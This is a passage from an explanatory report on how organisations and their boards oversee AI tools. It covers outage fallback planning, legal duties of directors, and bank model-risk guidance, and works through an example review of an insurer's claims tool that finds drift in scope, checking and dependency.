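An organisation with little spare capacity recovers slowly even from a short outage. If a council receives 500 applications a day and staff can decide only 180 without the system, a three-day outage would leave 3 × (500 − 180) = 960 applications waiting. If the council can normally decide 600 a day, it can clear only 100 of the backlog each day, so catching up would take almost ten more working days.

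To prepare for losing the system permanently, the council needs to know how long it would take to switch. It might estimate 20 weeks: eight to choose and contract a new supplier, then four each to rebuild the connections, run the tests and train the staff. If the present supplier has to give only 60 days' notice, the council faces a gap of about 11 weeks. It could shorten the gap by agreeing a longer notice period, or by choosing and testing a second supplier now. The cost of switching includes the new licence, staff time and a period of paying for both systems. The FSB lists switching cost and switching time among its suggested indicators, but finds little evidence that authorities assess in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service.

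The council can test these estimates only by switching the system off. It might begin with one team for half a day, on applications that can safely wait, and extend the drill once it has fixed the first problems. The drill should also cut off connected software that would fail in a real outage, such as the search tool that finds an applicant's earlier records. Managers would count how many applications the team decided and have experienced staff check a sample for mistakes, since a team could work quickly by deciding carelessly.

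Suppose the drill shows that three of the 12 assessors are on leave and the others each manage ten applications a day instead of 15. The council can then handle 90 a day, or 18% of the work, which is half of what it had assumed. A three-day outage would leave a backlog of 1,230 applications, which would take more than 12 further working days to clear.

A drill can also show what staff do when the official system is unavailable. Walker and Fallon Smith warn company directors that employees look for unapproved tools when the approved ones can't keep up. In an outage, an assessor trying to help might paste an applicant's medical details into a personal chatbot account.

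Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required most of the banks, insurers and other financial firms it covers to test their continuity plans for critical functions at least once a year. They also need exit plans for the technology suppliers that support those functions. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes the FSB's international recommended practices of October 2026, which cover supplier concentration and business continuity but are voluntary.

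### How much fallback is worth paying for?

Organisations normally come to depend on useful technology. Few offices could go back to typewriters, and nobody thinks they should employ typists in case the computers fail. Outside suppliers can also be more reliable than the alternative, and the FSB lists better operational resilience as one of their possible benefits. GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms, welcomed the FSB's recognition that not adopting AI may also create risks.

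The council's figures support this argument up to a point. Eight extra assessors would cost, say, £320,000 a year. If the council expects three days of outages a year, and each day costs £30,000 in overtime and late decisions, the extra staff could save at most £90,000 a year. They would also get out of practice like everyone else unless they spent their time deciding applications by hand.

Suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that the council loses its supplier and needs 80 working days to replace it. At £30,000 a day, that loss would cost £2.4 million, or an average of £120,000 a year. The extra assessors would still be too expensive, because they could save no more than £210,000 a year. But a tested second supplier that cut the gap from 80 days to 20 would be worth up to £90,000 a year, and might well cost less. These averages depend heavily on the 5%, which is a guess.

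Keeping assessors in practice costs less than employing spare staff. If the 12 assessors each worked by hand for one day a month, the council would use 144 working days a year, or about £29,000 at £200 a day. This would be useful work rather than idle capacity, because the assessors' decisions would provide an independent check on the system's drafts, provided they did not see the drafts first. Assessors who can still decide an application themselves are also better able to notice when the system gets one wrong.

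An average cost is a poor guide where a delay could do serious harm. If 80 of the 500 daily applications come from people about to lose their homes, the council may decide that those must be processed even when the system is down. The 90 a day that staff processed in the drill would be just enough, as long as they could pick out the urgent cases without the system. The other 420 could perhaps wait a week.

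The objection to dependence is therefore strongest when nobody has chosen it. Reliance can grow in small, convenient steps, and a manager who doesn't replace a retiring assessor may not realise that the council has lost a twelfth of its fallback. In a June 2026 consultation document, the Financial Stability Board describes boards considering dependence on third parties when they set limits on the use of AI. A council that knows it could manage without the system for three days, but not three weeks, may reasonably accept that and spend the money on housing.

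## How much a board should see, and how often

A board can decide how much to rely on an AI system only if someone raises the question. Schools of thought differ on whether management should handle most such questions itself or bring them to the board.

### The case for leaving drift to management

On this view, a board should make sure that a monitoring process exists, that competent people run it and that serious problems reach the directors, and should leave everything else to management.

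The most obvious reason a board can't review every AI system closely is lack of time. Suppose an insurer has 40 AI systems and its board meets eight times a year for four hours. Spending ten minutes on each system every quarter would take almost 27 of the board's 32 hours. That would leave about five hours for the accounts, strategy, pay and everything else, and ten minutes would still be too short to understand a regression test.

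Directors also rarely have the training to interpret a monitor's readings. If the red readings are mostly false alarms, a board that reacted to each one would press managers to repair tools that work. In Vaquet and Hinder's tests on artificial data streams, needless retraining usually made results worse.

Even expert directors with plenty of time would also find it hard to hold the claims manager to account for the results if they had chosen the fraud score at which the tool recommends an investigation, because the manager would answer that the board chose the score. Directors are useful critics partly because they did not make the decisions they criticise.

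### The case for putting the question to the board

Monitoring covers what its designers chose to measure, which is usually performance. The insurer's board approved an arrangement in which a handler decides claims. If handlers now accept whatever the tool recommends, the software in effect settles claims, and somebody has to decide whether the insurer still wants handlers to do so. Evidence that the tool performs well doesn't resolve that question. Under Erpenbach's functional continuity review, directors would regularly consider it.

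Managers may be the wrong people to decide this. A claims manager who has cut the team from 19 to seven has good reason to see the tool's larger role as a success, and may be right. But the saving appears in this year's budget, while the manager's successor may bear the cost of a long outage. New uses also cross departments, so the claims manager may not know that the renewals team uses the tool's output, and the renewals manager never had to get a tool approved.

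A chief executive also sits above both departments and might be able to settle the matter without the board. The better reason to involve the board is that boards normally set the limit on how much loss the owners should accept. How long the insurer could manage without the tool, and how much it would pay to shorten that time, depend on that limit. Directors can discuss it without statistics.

The two camps disagree about whether a board should review a tool whose results are good but whose role has grown. Neither wants directors to study tables of drift scores. Supporters of delegation would leave such a tool to management unless it is flagged through the reporting process, but that process covers only what somebody specified. Supporters of board involvement can easily forget how many systems are trivial. If five of the insurer's 40 systems seriously affect customers or would be hard to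 replace, reviewing each for half an hour twice a year would take five hours a year. That seems reasonable, and the other 35 can stay with management.

### What boards hear now

Surveys suggest that many boards have only recently begun to discuss AI. Deloitte's second global boardroom survey on AI, published in 2025, covered about 700 directors and senior executives. About 31% said AI was not on their board's agenda, down from 45% in the previous survey. Two thirds said their board had little or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79%. In a 2025 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors, about 62% of American public-company directors said their full board set aside time for AI.

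Agenda time is a poor measure of oversight, because a board may spend it deciding what to buy next. The survey figures don't show whether anyone told the directors that an approved system had changed. They are also more than a year old, and people who answer surveys about AI may be more interested in it than their colleagues.

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 34% of British financial firms said they completely understood the AI technologies they used. Another 46% said they understood them partly, mainly because outside companies had supplied the models. Yet 84% had made someone responsible for their AI framework. A board that relies on management to watch for drift may therefore be relying on a named person who doesn't fully understand the system either. This weakens the case for delegation, but it doesn't show that directors would understand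 the system better.

### Directors' duties in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely determine when their directors are liable for poor oversight. The leading case, from 1996, concerned the healthcare company Caremark. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that, under the doctrine that grew out of it, directors can be liable if they failed to set up a reasonable system for getting information, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it or its warnings. In both cases they must have acted in bad faith, and even gross carelessness is not enough.

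The judge in the 1996 case called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Winning became somewhat easier in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company said it had followed food-safety regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, replying that this did not imply any system for monitoring food safety "at the board level", according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). For a company that makes only ice cream, safe food is "mission critical", and the board itself has to make an effort to monitor it.

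Two cases against Boeing's directors show how much oversight courts now expect of a board. After two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued on the company's behalf, alleging that the board had no real system for overseeing safety. The court let the claim proceed, and the parties settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. In response to the crashes, Boeing had created a board committee on aerospace safety, and managers had begun to present safety risks at every board meeting. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, and shareholders sued again.

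On 13 August 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the new claims, in which shareholders had argued that almost every report on manufacturing risk was a warning that the board ignored. The court answered that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", according to Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*. Their firm represents Boeing and the directors, but other accounts of the ruling agree. A warning must also be "sufficiently similar" to the disaster that follows, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) notes, so a report of general risk is not enough.

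Detailed reporting counted in the board's favour in the Boeing ruling, which should reassure any directors who worry that learning more about AI drift will give plaintiffs more warnings to accuse them of ignoring. Boards with little evidence of oversight are in more danger. In September 2025 the same court mostly refused to dismiss claims that former directors and officers of the drug company Teligent had failed to set up and maintain oversight of compliance with FDA rules, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*.

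As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Shareholders have since brought suits in California's federal courts. One accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring signs that the company was training models unlawfully on creative works, images and voiceprints (Law360, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). Another makes a similar complaint about copyright against Apple's executives and directors (Law360, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). Both suits make allegations about how companies build AI, so a ruling on them might reveal little about oversight of a tool that changes after approval.

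In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI leaves the legal standard unchanged but changes the evidence of good faith. Many companies now use AI to detect fraud or filter internal complaints, so it partly determines which warnings reach the board. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never receive, but they may be in trouble if they learn that the detector is failing and do nothing. Matera lists model drift among the signs of such a failure, and adds that a fall in alerts can be as worrying as a rise.

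Suppose the insurer's board receives a quarterly count of claims the tool flagged as suspicious, and the count halves. Fraud may have fallen, or the tool may have stopped recognising it. A director who takes the lower count as good news without asking why has probably not acted in bad faith. But if the head of claims has also reported that the tool is missing known frauds, and the board still does nothing, a court might find bad faith.

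Delaware law therefore largely supports the case for delegation. A board that sets up a sensible reporting system, reads the reports and responds to them is unlikely to be held liable, even if its decisions turn out badly. Under *Marchand*, the board must do some of this itself where the risk is central to the business. However, the doctrine deals mainly with breaches of the law and with disasters that directors could see coming. Directors keep wide discretion over ordinary business judgements, such as whether to let staff rely more heavily on a tool, and a board can meet the standard without ever discussing that question.

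### The UK's declaration on material controls

The UK relies more on disclosure. Its Corporate Governance Code applies to many companies listed in London, which must follow each provision or explain why they have not. Under Provision 29, the board should monitor the company's risk management and internal controls and review how well they work at least once a year. For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, the annual report should also declare whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. It should describe any that were not and what the company is doing about them. A company whose financial year matches the calendar year will publish its first declaration in 2027.

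The Code leaves each board to decide which controls are material. Its accompanying guidance includes new technologies, such as AI, among the areas a board might consider. If the insurer were a listed company, it might count the rule that a handler decides every claim as a material control. The directors would then need evidence beyond a written procedure that handlers do decide. If the insurer left that rule out, the declaration could be accurate without the board ever asking whether handlers decide.

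The declaration is also limited to a single date. If handlers stopped checking in February and managers fixed this in November, the control would be effective on 31 December. The board ought to notice the lapse in its yearly review, but need not mention it in the declaration.

### American bank guidance, before and after April 2026

For 15 years, guidance from American bank supervisors described in some detail what a board should do about models. The text was attached to the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the same text for the banks it supervises; OCC (2011) is the fuller document. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2.

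| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The board | With senior management, sets up the framework; keeps model risk within its tolerance; receives regular reports | No stated role |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval; depends partly on materiality |
| Review of policies | Once a year, by the board or its delegates | No fixed interval |
| Changes to a model | Material changes need validation | The frequency and scope of changes affect when and how to validate |
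| Staff who override a model | Track overrides and the reasons for them | No specific advice |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |
| Banks it mainly concerns | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Those with over $30 billion in assets |

SR 11-7 expected bank staff, rather than the board, to review each model yearly, and they could simply confirm that earlier testing still held. The board could delegate most of the work, but it had to decide how much model risk the bank could tolerate, read reports on significant models and on all models together, and order changes if the risk was too high. This is close to what supporters of delegation recommend, although directors did have to judge the bank's total model risk.

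SR 11-7 also dealt with use. It called for monitoring to confirm that staff were using a model as intended and that any extension beyond its original scope was valid. It warned that a high rate of overrides suggests a model needs rebuilding, but it did not warn about a rate that falls towards zero, which is the likelier sign of trouble at the insurer.

SR 26-2 is shorter and looser than the guidance it replaced. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that banks had complained of examiners applying the old text more rigidly than its drafters intended, particularly to small banks. The change is weak evidence on whether boards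 should see more or less, because the agencies were trying to lighten a burden and did not report that board oversight of models had failed.

Under SR 26-2, how often a bank monitors a model depends on the type of model, whether new data or methods have become available, and materiality. Materiality combines the model's exposure (how much its output matters to business decisions) with its purpose. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than keep it on a list, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. This is sensible, but usage drift can raise exposure without any change to the model. If the insurer first used its tool only for claims below £500 and later for all claims, a materiality rating from the first month would leave the department's most important tool with the least monitoring.

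The agencies warn that a sound model with accurate output can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies or misuses it, and they suggest further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use. However, they do not make anyone responsible for noticing misuse or a new use. SR 26-2 advises banks to name the people responsible for each activity in a model's life, but gives the directors no part in it.

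The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank must rely on its general risk management for these tools. The bad updates of 2025 and 2026 involved tools of this kind. In April the agencies also announced that they would ask banks how they use AI, which may lead to new guidance.

### NIST on what to monitor

If supervisors no longer prescribe a schedule, an organisation might look to the people who monitor AI systems. In 2025 Rao and colleagues gathered their views for NIST at three workshops. One had 33 staff from federal agencies, another 26 experts from universities, companies and non-profit groups, and the third, for NIST's AI Consortium, 157 participants. (NIST gives a total of more than 250, though these figures add up to 216.) Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and following citations and suggestions.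 Two reviewers then sorted remarks from the workshops and extracts from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

| Category | What it covers | What the insurer might check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Errors in a sample of re-examined claims |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Hours when the tool was slow or unavailable |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How many wrong recommendations handlers catch |
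| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Letters with hidden instructions to the tool |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Whether refusals follow the rules on claims |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether customers in some districts wait longer for payment |

Design drift and data drift would appear mostly under functionality, and usage drift mostly under human factors. None of the six categories clearly covers whether the organisation could manage without the system, so a board that adopted the list as its reporting template would have to add that. Operational monitoring would record an outage but would not show that the remaining handlers could no longer settle claims unaided.

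Human factors made up a larger share of the remarks at the workshops than of the material in the papers, and raised a wider range of problems than the other categories. Rao and colleagues cautiously suggest that the subject may be relatively underexplored. The difference could have other causes, since the mix of papers depends partly on where the search started, and people at a workshop may talk most about whatever is freshest in their minds. But Rao and colleagues are probably right, because Raees and Papangelis looked at a different set of studies and also found little research on how reliance develops.

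NIST offers no answer on how often to monitor. Rao and colleagues list the right frequency among the open questions, along with whether the calendar, events or both should determine it. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" It was also unsettled who should do the monitoring and who should fix any problems found.

Participants also raised the problem of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to meet it. If the insurer's directors demand an override rate of at least 5%, handlers can reach it by rejecting a few harmless recommendations a day. The catch rate is harder to fake, provided that somebody outside the claims department chooses and checks the sample.

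### Calendar or trigger?

An organisation can review a system on fixed dates or when an agreed event occurs. Each method misses changes that the other would find.

| Change at the insurer | Yearly review in January | Re-approval trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model in February | Finds it 11 months later | Works at once, if the supplier gives notice |
| Handlers check slightly less each month | Finds it, if somebody measures the catch rate | Nothing happens on any one day to set it off |
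| The renewals team starts using the output | Finds it, if reviewers look beyond the claims department | Works only if the team realises it must report the new use |
| Flood claims surge in March and end in May | May find nothing unusual by January | Works, if somebody is monitoring the claims |

The main problem with reviewing systems on a fixed schedule is delay. A change that happens at a random time will wait six months on average for a yearly review, and six or seven weeks for a quarterly one. Suppose a bad update leads to 40 extra wrong decisions a week. On average, about 1,040 of them would be made before a yearly review, and about 260 before a quarterly one. A fixed schedule also means reviewing systems that haven't changed, and reviewers who find nothing year after year may start copying the last report.

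Triggers avoid that waste, but someone has to foresee the event and then admit that it has happened. Gradual change is even harder to catch with a trigger. Suppose handlers catch 80% of the tool's mistakes, and the rate falls by two percentage points a month. A trigger set for a drop of more than five points since the previous month will never go off. After a year the catch rate is 56%. If the tool is wrong on 200 claims a week, wrong decisions have risen from 40 to 88 a week.

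As with small updates, it is better to compare the rate with its level at approval, which would set off the trigger in the third month. But this works only if somebody measures the rate every month, so the trigger still depends on a schedule. Triggers are enough on their own only for events that happen at a definite time and that somebody notices, such as a new model, a new group of users, a new supplier or a cut in staff. For anything that builds up slowly, the organisation needs to measure on a schedule, whether or not a threshold then decides what reaches the board. SR 11-7 combined a schedule with triggers, with a yearly review of each model and new validation after any material change.

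The right interval depends on what is at stake. Let C be the cost of one review, k the average number of harmful changes a year that no trigger catches, and h the harm that each does for every year it lasts. If reviews are T years apart, reviewing costs C/T a year. Each missed change lasts T/2 years on average, so the harm comes to khT/2 a year. The total is lowest when

T = √(2C / kh).

Suppose a full review of the claims tool costs £10,000, the triggers miss one harmful change every two years, and each such change would cost £160,000 if it lasted a year. Then T is √(20,000 / 80,000), or half a year. For a minor tool where the harm would be £10,000 a year and the other figures are the same, T is two years.

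Reviewing every system once a year would therefore be too infrequent for the claims tool and waste money on the minor one, which supports the agencies' decision to tie frequency to materiality. The inputs are guesses, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in them. If the insurer has underestimated the harm by a factor of four, its interval is only twice as long as it should be. The formula assumes that a review finds whatever has changed and that the harm is the same from the first day, but a gradual increase in reliance does little harm at first and more later.

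Managers, rather than the full board, can run most of the reviews and deal with most triggers. The directors should agree which events come to them, including any that give a system a new kind of decision to make or remove the staff who could do the work without it. They should also look at the important systems on a fixed date, even if no trigger has been reported, because one may have gone unreported.

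## A periodic review of scope, performance and dependency, worked through

Suppose that on the review date, the claims manager tells the insurer's board that handlers overrode 1.2% of the tool's recommendations last quarter, down from 4.8% at approval. That figure is ambiguous, and the directors may each draw a different conclusion from it unless they have already agreed on what would be good enough.

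### What makes a review evaluative

In *The Nature of Evaluation Part I*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1999) explains that a defensible judgement of value usually needs both a factual premise and a value premise. For example, the fact that handlers catch 20% of the tool's mistakes supports the conclusion that checking is too weak only when combined with the value premise that they should catch at least half.

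Ozeki, Coryn and Schröter (2019), in *Evaluation logic in practice*, describe the procedure in four steps: choose the criteria, set a standard for each, measure performance against them, and combine the results into a judgement. They surveyed members of the American Evaluation Association and found that about 72% were unfamiliar with this logic, although many followed parts of it. Only about 61% set performance standards. If professional evaluators often don't set standards, the managers who write board papers probably don't either.

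A report that gives "just the facts" without standards isn't neutral, because it leaves the judgement to somebody who may not know what matters to the people affected. In *Criteria and standards*, the evaluator Julian King points out that anyone who calls something "OK" is already using criteria and standards, perhaps without knowing it. King also advises agreeing on the standards before gathering evidence, because people with an interest in the result may otherwise change them. For example, a claims manager who learns that handlers catch 20% of mistakes may sincerely conclude that 20% is plenty.

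A review needs a baseline to detect change and a standard to judge the result. Scriven, in *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, distinguishes ranking, which puts things in order, from grading, which measures each against a fixed standard. The best of a bad set may have very little merit. Most monitoring for drift checks whether the system is better or worse than before, so it works like a ranking of two versions. This can't show whether the system is good enough, because it can get worse and still be good enough, or stay the same without ever having been good enough.

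Scriven also objects to judging a programme by whether it met its makers' goals, because the goals may have been too low or the side effects may matter more. The insurer bought its tool to settle claims faster, and it does. But customers also need the right decision on their claims, and settling them faster does not guarantee that.

A judgement of this kind does not require an explanation. Scriven notes that people evaluated aspirin for fifty years without any idea of how it worked. The insurer's directors can likewise conclude that checking is too weak before anyone knows why, although they will usually need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

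### Three questions and their standards

The example below uses the same invented insurer with new invented figures. The tool makes recommendations on 10,000 claims a month. When the directors approved it, they agreed on three questions for later reviews and set a standard for each.

The scope question is whether the tool still does the job the board approved, which is the core of Erpenbach's functional continuity review. The insurer allows at most 1% of recommendations to concern types of claim outside the approval, which leaves room for a few misfiled claims. Checking scope does not test accuracy, but it can reveal usage drift, when the tool gains new purposes or users, and design drift that gives it new powers, such as permission to pay claims.

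On performance, the directors asked whether the final decisions were good enough. Handlers working without the tool got 5% of claims wrong in the trial, so the directors set an error limit of 4% for handlers working with it. They also required handlers to catch at least half of the tool's mistakes, which allowed for some slippage from the 60% caught in the trial. They wanted this minimum even if results were good, because a bad update does more harm when handlers check less.

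Every kind of drift can affect performance. Data drift, concept drift and design drift can change how often the tool is wrong, and usage drift can change how many of its mistakes handlers catch. Measuring the tool's error rate separately from the handlers' catch rate shows whether the problem lies with the tool or with the checking. If the tool has got worse, the reviewers need the supplier's update record, and perhaps a PSI on recent claims, to find out why. They will detect concept drift only if they know the current right answers, such as how a court now treats slow leaks.

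The question about dependency is whether the insurer could manage without the tool. The directors decided that trained staff should be able to settle at least 5,000 claims a month by hand, half the normal number, which they thought would cover the urgent ones. Asking this can reveal a gradual loss of staff and skill, which may not affect results while the tool is running.

### Gathering the evidence

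To check scope, the reviewers count the recommendations in the tool's log by type of claim. The board approved the tool for damage to buildings and belongings, but 15% of its recommendations, or 1,500 a month, now concern injuries to visitors, which home policies often cover. Nobody approved the tool for injury claims. The count has no sampling error because it covers every recommendation. The reviewers also ask other departments what they do with the output, since the log does not record that.

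To check performance, they draw a random sample of 500 recent claims of the approved types for blind re-review. Experienced handlers from outside the department decide each claim from the file, without seeing the tool's recommendation or the original decision. Two of them work on each claim independently, and a third settles any disagreement. The insurer followed the same procedure at approval.

The sample must actually be random. NAIC's *Section D of Chapter 14—Sampling* (2014), draft guidance from the association of US state insurance regulators, describes an examiner who avoids the files on the bottom shelf because they are inconvenient. Those files may all belong to one claims handler, whose work then escapes review. The draft also tells examiners who choose a sample in advance to make sure that nobody disturbs the files before the review. For the insurer, the inconvenient files might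 be claims still in dispute, which are harder to retrieve and more likely to contain mistakes.

The two re-reviews gave these results.

| | At approval | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Claims re-reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Tool's recommendation wrong | 40 (8%) | 30 (6%) |
| Wrong recommendations that handlers caught | 24 | 6 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |
| Final decisions wrong | 16 (3.2%) | 24 (4.8%) |
| Override rate | 4.8% | 1.2% |

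In these samples, decisions got worse even though the tool improved, because handlers caught a smaller share of its mistakes. If they had still caught 60%, 12 decisions in 500 would have been wrong instead of 24.

The override rate fell from 4.8% to 1.2% of recommendations, mainly because checking weakened. The table assumes that every override was a correct catch. If handlers had still caught 60% of errors, they would have overridden 3.6% of the new tool's recommendations, since its error rate was 6%. The better tool therefore accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the fall, and weaker checking accounts for the other 2.4. Calculating the effect of weaker checking first attributes 3.2 points to checking and 0.4 to the tool, so checking is the larger cause in either order.

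The assumption about overrides is convenient but could mislead. If, at approval, handlers had also rejected ten correct recommendations, and they now reject none, the earlier total of wrong decisions would have been 26 (5.2%) instead of 16, and the present 4.8% would be an improvement. Raees and Papangelis find that research has somewhat overlooked this kind of under-reliance. In a real review, the insurer would not need the assumption, because the blind reviewers decide every claim in the sample, including those the tool got right.

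### How sure the insurer can be

The catch rates are based on only 40 wrong recommendations at approval and 30 now. The 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance variation in the samples, are about 45–74% at approval and 10–37% now, and they do not overlap. If checking had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap this large in only about one in a thousand pairs of samples.

The other two changes are much less certain. The interval for wrong final decisions is about 2.0–5.1% at approval and 3.2–7.0% now, and the difference is not statistically significant. If nothing had changed, about one pair of samples in five would still show a gap at least this large in one direction or the other. The tool's apparent improvement, from 8% to 6% wrong, is similarly uncertain. In summary, checking has weakened a great deal and decisions have probably got worse. A regression test would measure the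 tool's improvement more precisely.

Board papers often leave out such qualifications. A participant in the NIST workshops on monitoring told Rao and colleagues that recording uncertainty was "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

The insurer has become more dependent on the system because it has fewer people who can settle claims by hand. At approval it had 25 trained handlers, who could each settle about 400 claims a month, or 10,000 in total. It now has ten, who could settle 4,000. A half-day drill supported the estimate, though handlers may not be able to keep up that pace for a month. The staff cuts may also explain the weaker checking, since handlers now have about eight minutes per claim, down from the 20 that gave them time to read every file in full.

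### From findings to a verdict

Averaging the scores for each finding can hide a serious problem. Suppose the insurer gives its tool nine out of ten for speed, nine for cost, eight for accuracy and two for scope. The average is a respectable seven, even though the tool is doing work that nobody approved. Giving scope more weight would lower the average, but somebody would have to justify the weight. Scriven (2000), in *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists*, calls this kind of weighted total invalid, partly because an extra point on a criterion may matter a great deal at the bottom of the scale and hardly at all at the top.

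Scriven's alternative is the "bar", a minimum that no strength elsewhere can offset. If a job requires fluent Spanish, a candidate without it is rejected, however good the rest of the application. The insurer treats each of its standards as a bar and decides in advance what can happen when the tool misses one. According to Rao and colleagues, workshop participants were unclear about the plan after monitoring detected an anomaly.

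| Verdict | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The tool meets every standard, and the evidence is strong enough to show it | Nothing changes until the next review |
| Continue with conditions | The tool misses a standard, or the evidence is too weak to tell, but managers can put this right without changing the approved job | Managers get a deadline and report back |
| Return for approval | The tool's job, or the way people use it, is no longer what the board approved | The board decides afresh; until then, use continues only within limits |
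| Suspend | Continued use would probably do more harm than stopping | Staff stop using the tool until the board lifts the suspension |

Rules like these still depend on judgement. Stake, Migotsky and colleagues, in *The evolving syntheses of program value*, reject Scriven's claim that evaluation rests on criteria and standards. They argue that people already value things as they perceive them, and that a rule for combining the findings will not reduce bias, because bias enters through the statements of what people need. They have a point, since a claims manager who persuades the board to accept a catch rate of 15% has decided the result before the review begins. The remedy is to make the standard easy to challenge by writing it down. A director can dispute a figure of 15% and ask who proposed it much more easily than they can dispute a manager's impression that checking is fine.

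The reviewers put their findings to the directors on one page.

| Question | Standard | Finding | Confidence | Judgement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tool still doing the approved job? | At most 1% of recommendations on unapproved types of claim | 15%, all on injury claims | High for logged use; other teams may also use the output | Not met | Take the tool off injury claims |
| Are the final decisions good enough? | At most 4% wrong | 4.8% wrong (3.2% at approval) | Low; the true rate could be 3.2–7.0% | Probably not met | Re-review another 500 claims within three months |
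| Do handlers catch the tool's mistakes? | At least 50% caught | 20% caught (60% at approval) | High that the rate is below 50%; range 10–37% | Not met | Board to decide how much checking it wants |
| Could the insurer manage without the tool? | 5,000 claims a month by hand | 4,000 (10,000 at approval) | Moderate; based on staff numbers and a half-day drill | Not met | Bring back three trained handlers |

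The proposed verdict is to send the tool back to the board for approval. Until the board decides, handlers can keep using it for the approved types of claim, subject to the actions in the table.

The claims manager might reasonably argue for continuing with conditions, since managers could return the tool to its approved scope within days by taking it off injury claims. But scope is not the only failure. The board approved an arrangement in which a tool advises and a handler decides. Handlers now correct only one mistake in five, and have eight minutes to find it, so that description no longer fits even the approved claims. The fall in the catch rate is also the best-supported result of the re-review. The board might choose to pay for more checking, or openly accept lighter checking on simple claims if there is good evidence that the tool handles them well. Either would be a new decision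 about how much the insurer should rely on the tool, which a manager should not make alone.

The case for suspension is weaker. Without the tool, 6,000 claims a month would go unsettled. Decisions would also be little more accurate, because handlers working alone got 5% of claims wrong in the trial and have had less practice since. If the re-review had found 15% of final decisions wrong, suspension might have been right despite the backlog.

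The actions also affect one another. Settling 1,500 injury claims by hand would take 500 of the roughly 1,330 hours that ten handlers have each month. That would leave just under six minutes for each of the other 8,500 claims, so enforcing the approved scope without adding handlers would weaken checking further. Three more handlers would raise the time to nearly nine minutes per claim, which is slightly more than now but not enough to restore the checking that the board originally approved. The larger team could also settle 5,200 claims a month by hand in an emergency.

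### When the measure becomes a target

The most serious objection to this method is that people will learn to pass the review, as Goodhart's law predicts. Scriven distinguishes a criterion, which is part of what makes something good, from an indicator, which only tends to accompany it. For a watch, accuracy is a criterion and an expensive brand name is an indicator. Scriven holds that people can fake an indicator but not a criterion, which is valid by definition. This is a reason to judge the insurer by its wrong decisions instead of its override rate. But a criterion still has to be measured, and people can fake the measurement.

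One example is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which pays food benefits to people on low incomes in the United States. Each state decides who qualifies, re-checks a random sample of its own decisions and reports an error rate. The federal Food and Nutrition Service then re-checks some of the sample. These checks measure wrong decisions directly, much as the insurer's re-review does. The federal government paid bonuses to states with low or improving error rates and could penalise states with high ones.

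The USDA Office of Inspector General's *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015) reports that all eight states the auditors visited had weakened the quality control process. Consultants or special committees worked on individual cases to explain errors away before the states reported them. The Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) replied that the auditors had examined only 140 cases and had not considered other reasons for falling error rates. The auditors answered that they had chosen the cases at random and that the sharp falls had generally come after a state hired a consultant.

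Later findings support the auditors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, the state agency admitted that a consultant had trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct and, if they could not, to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. When reviewers objected, their manager pressured them into complying. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* reports that the Food and Nutrition Service's investigation found "biased practices" at 42 of the 53 agencies that ran the programme.

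Removing just five of the 24 wrong decisions from the sample would lower the insurer's error rate from 4.8% to 3.8%, which is within the limit. An honest change to the definition of an error can have a similar effect. In 2012 the Food and Nutrition Service raised the smallest error that counted towards a state's rate from $25 to $50, which lowered reported error rates without correcting any payment.

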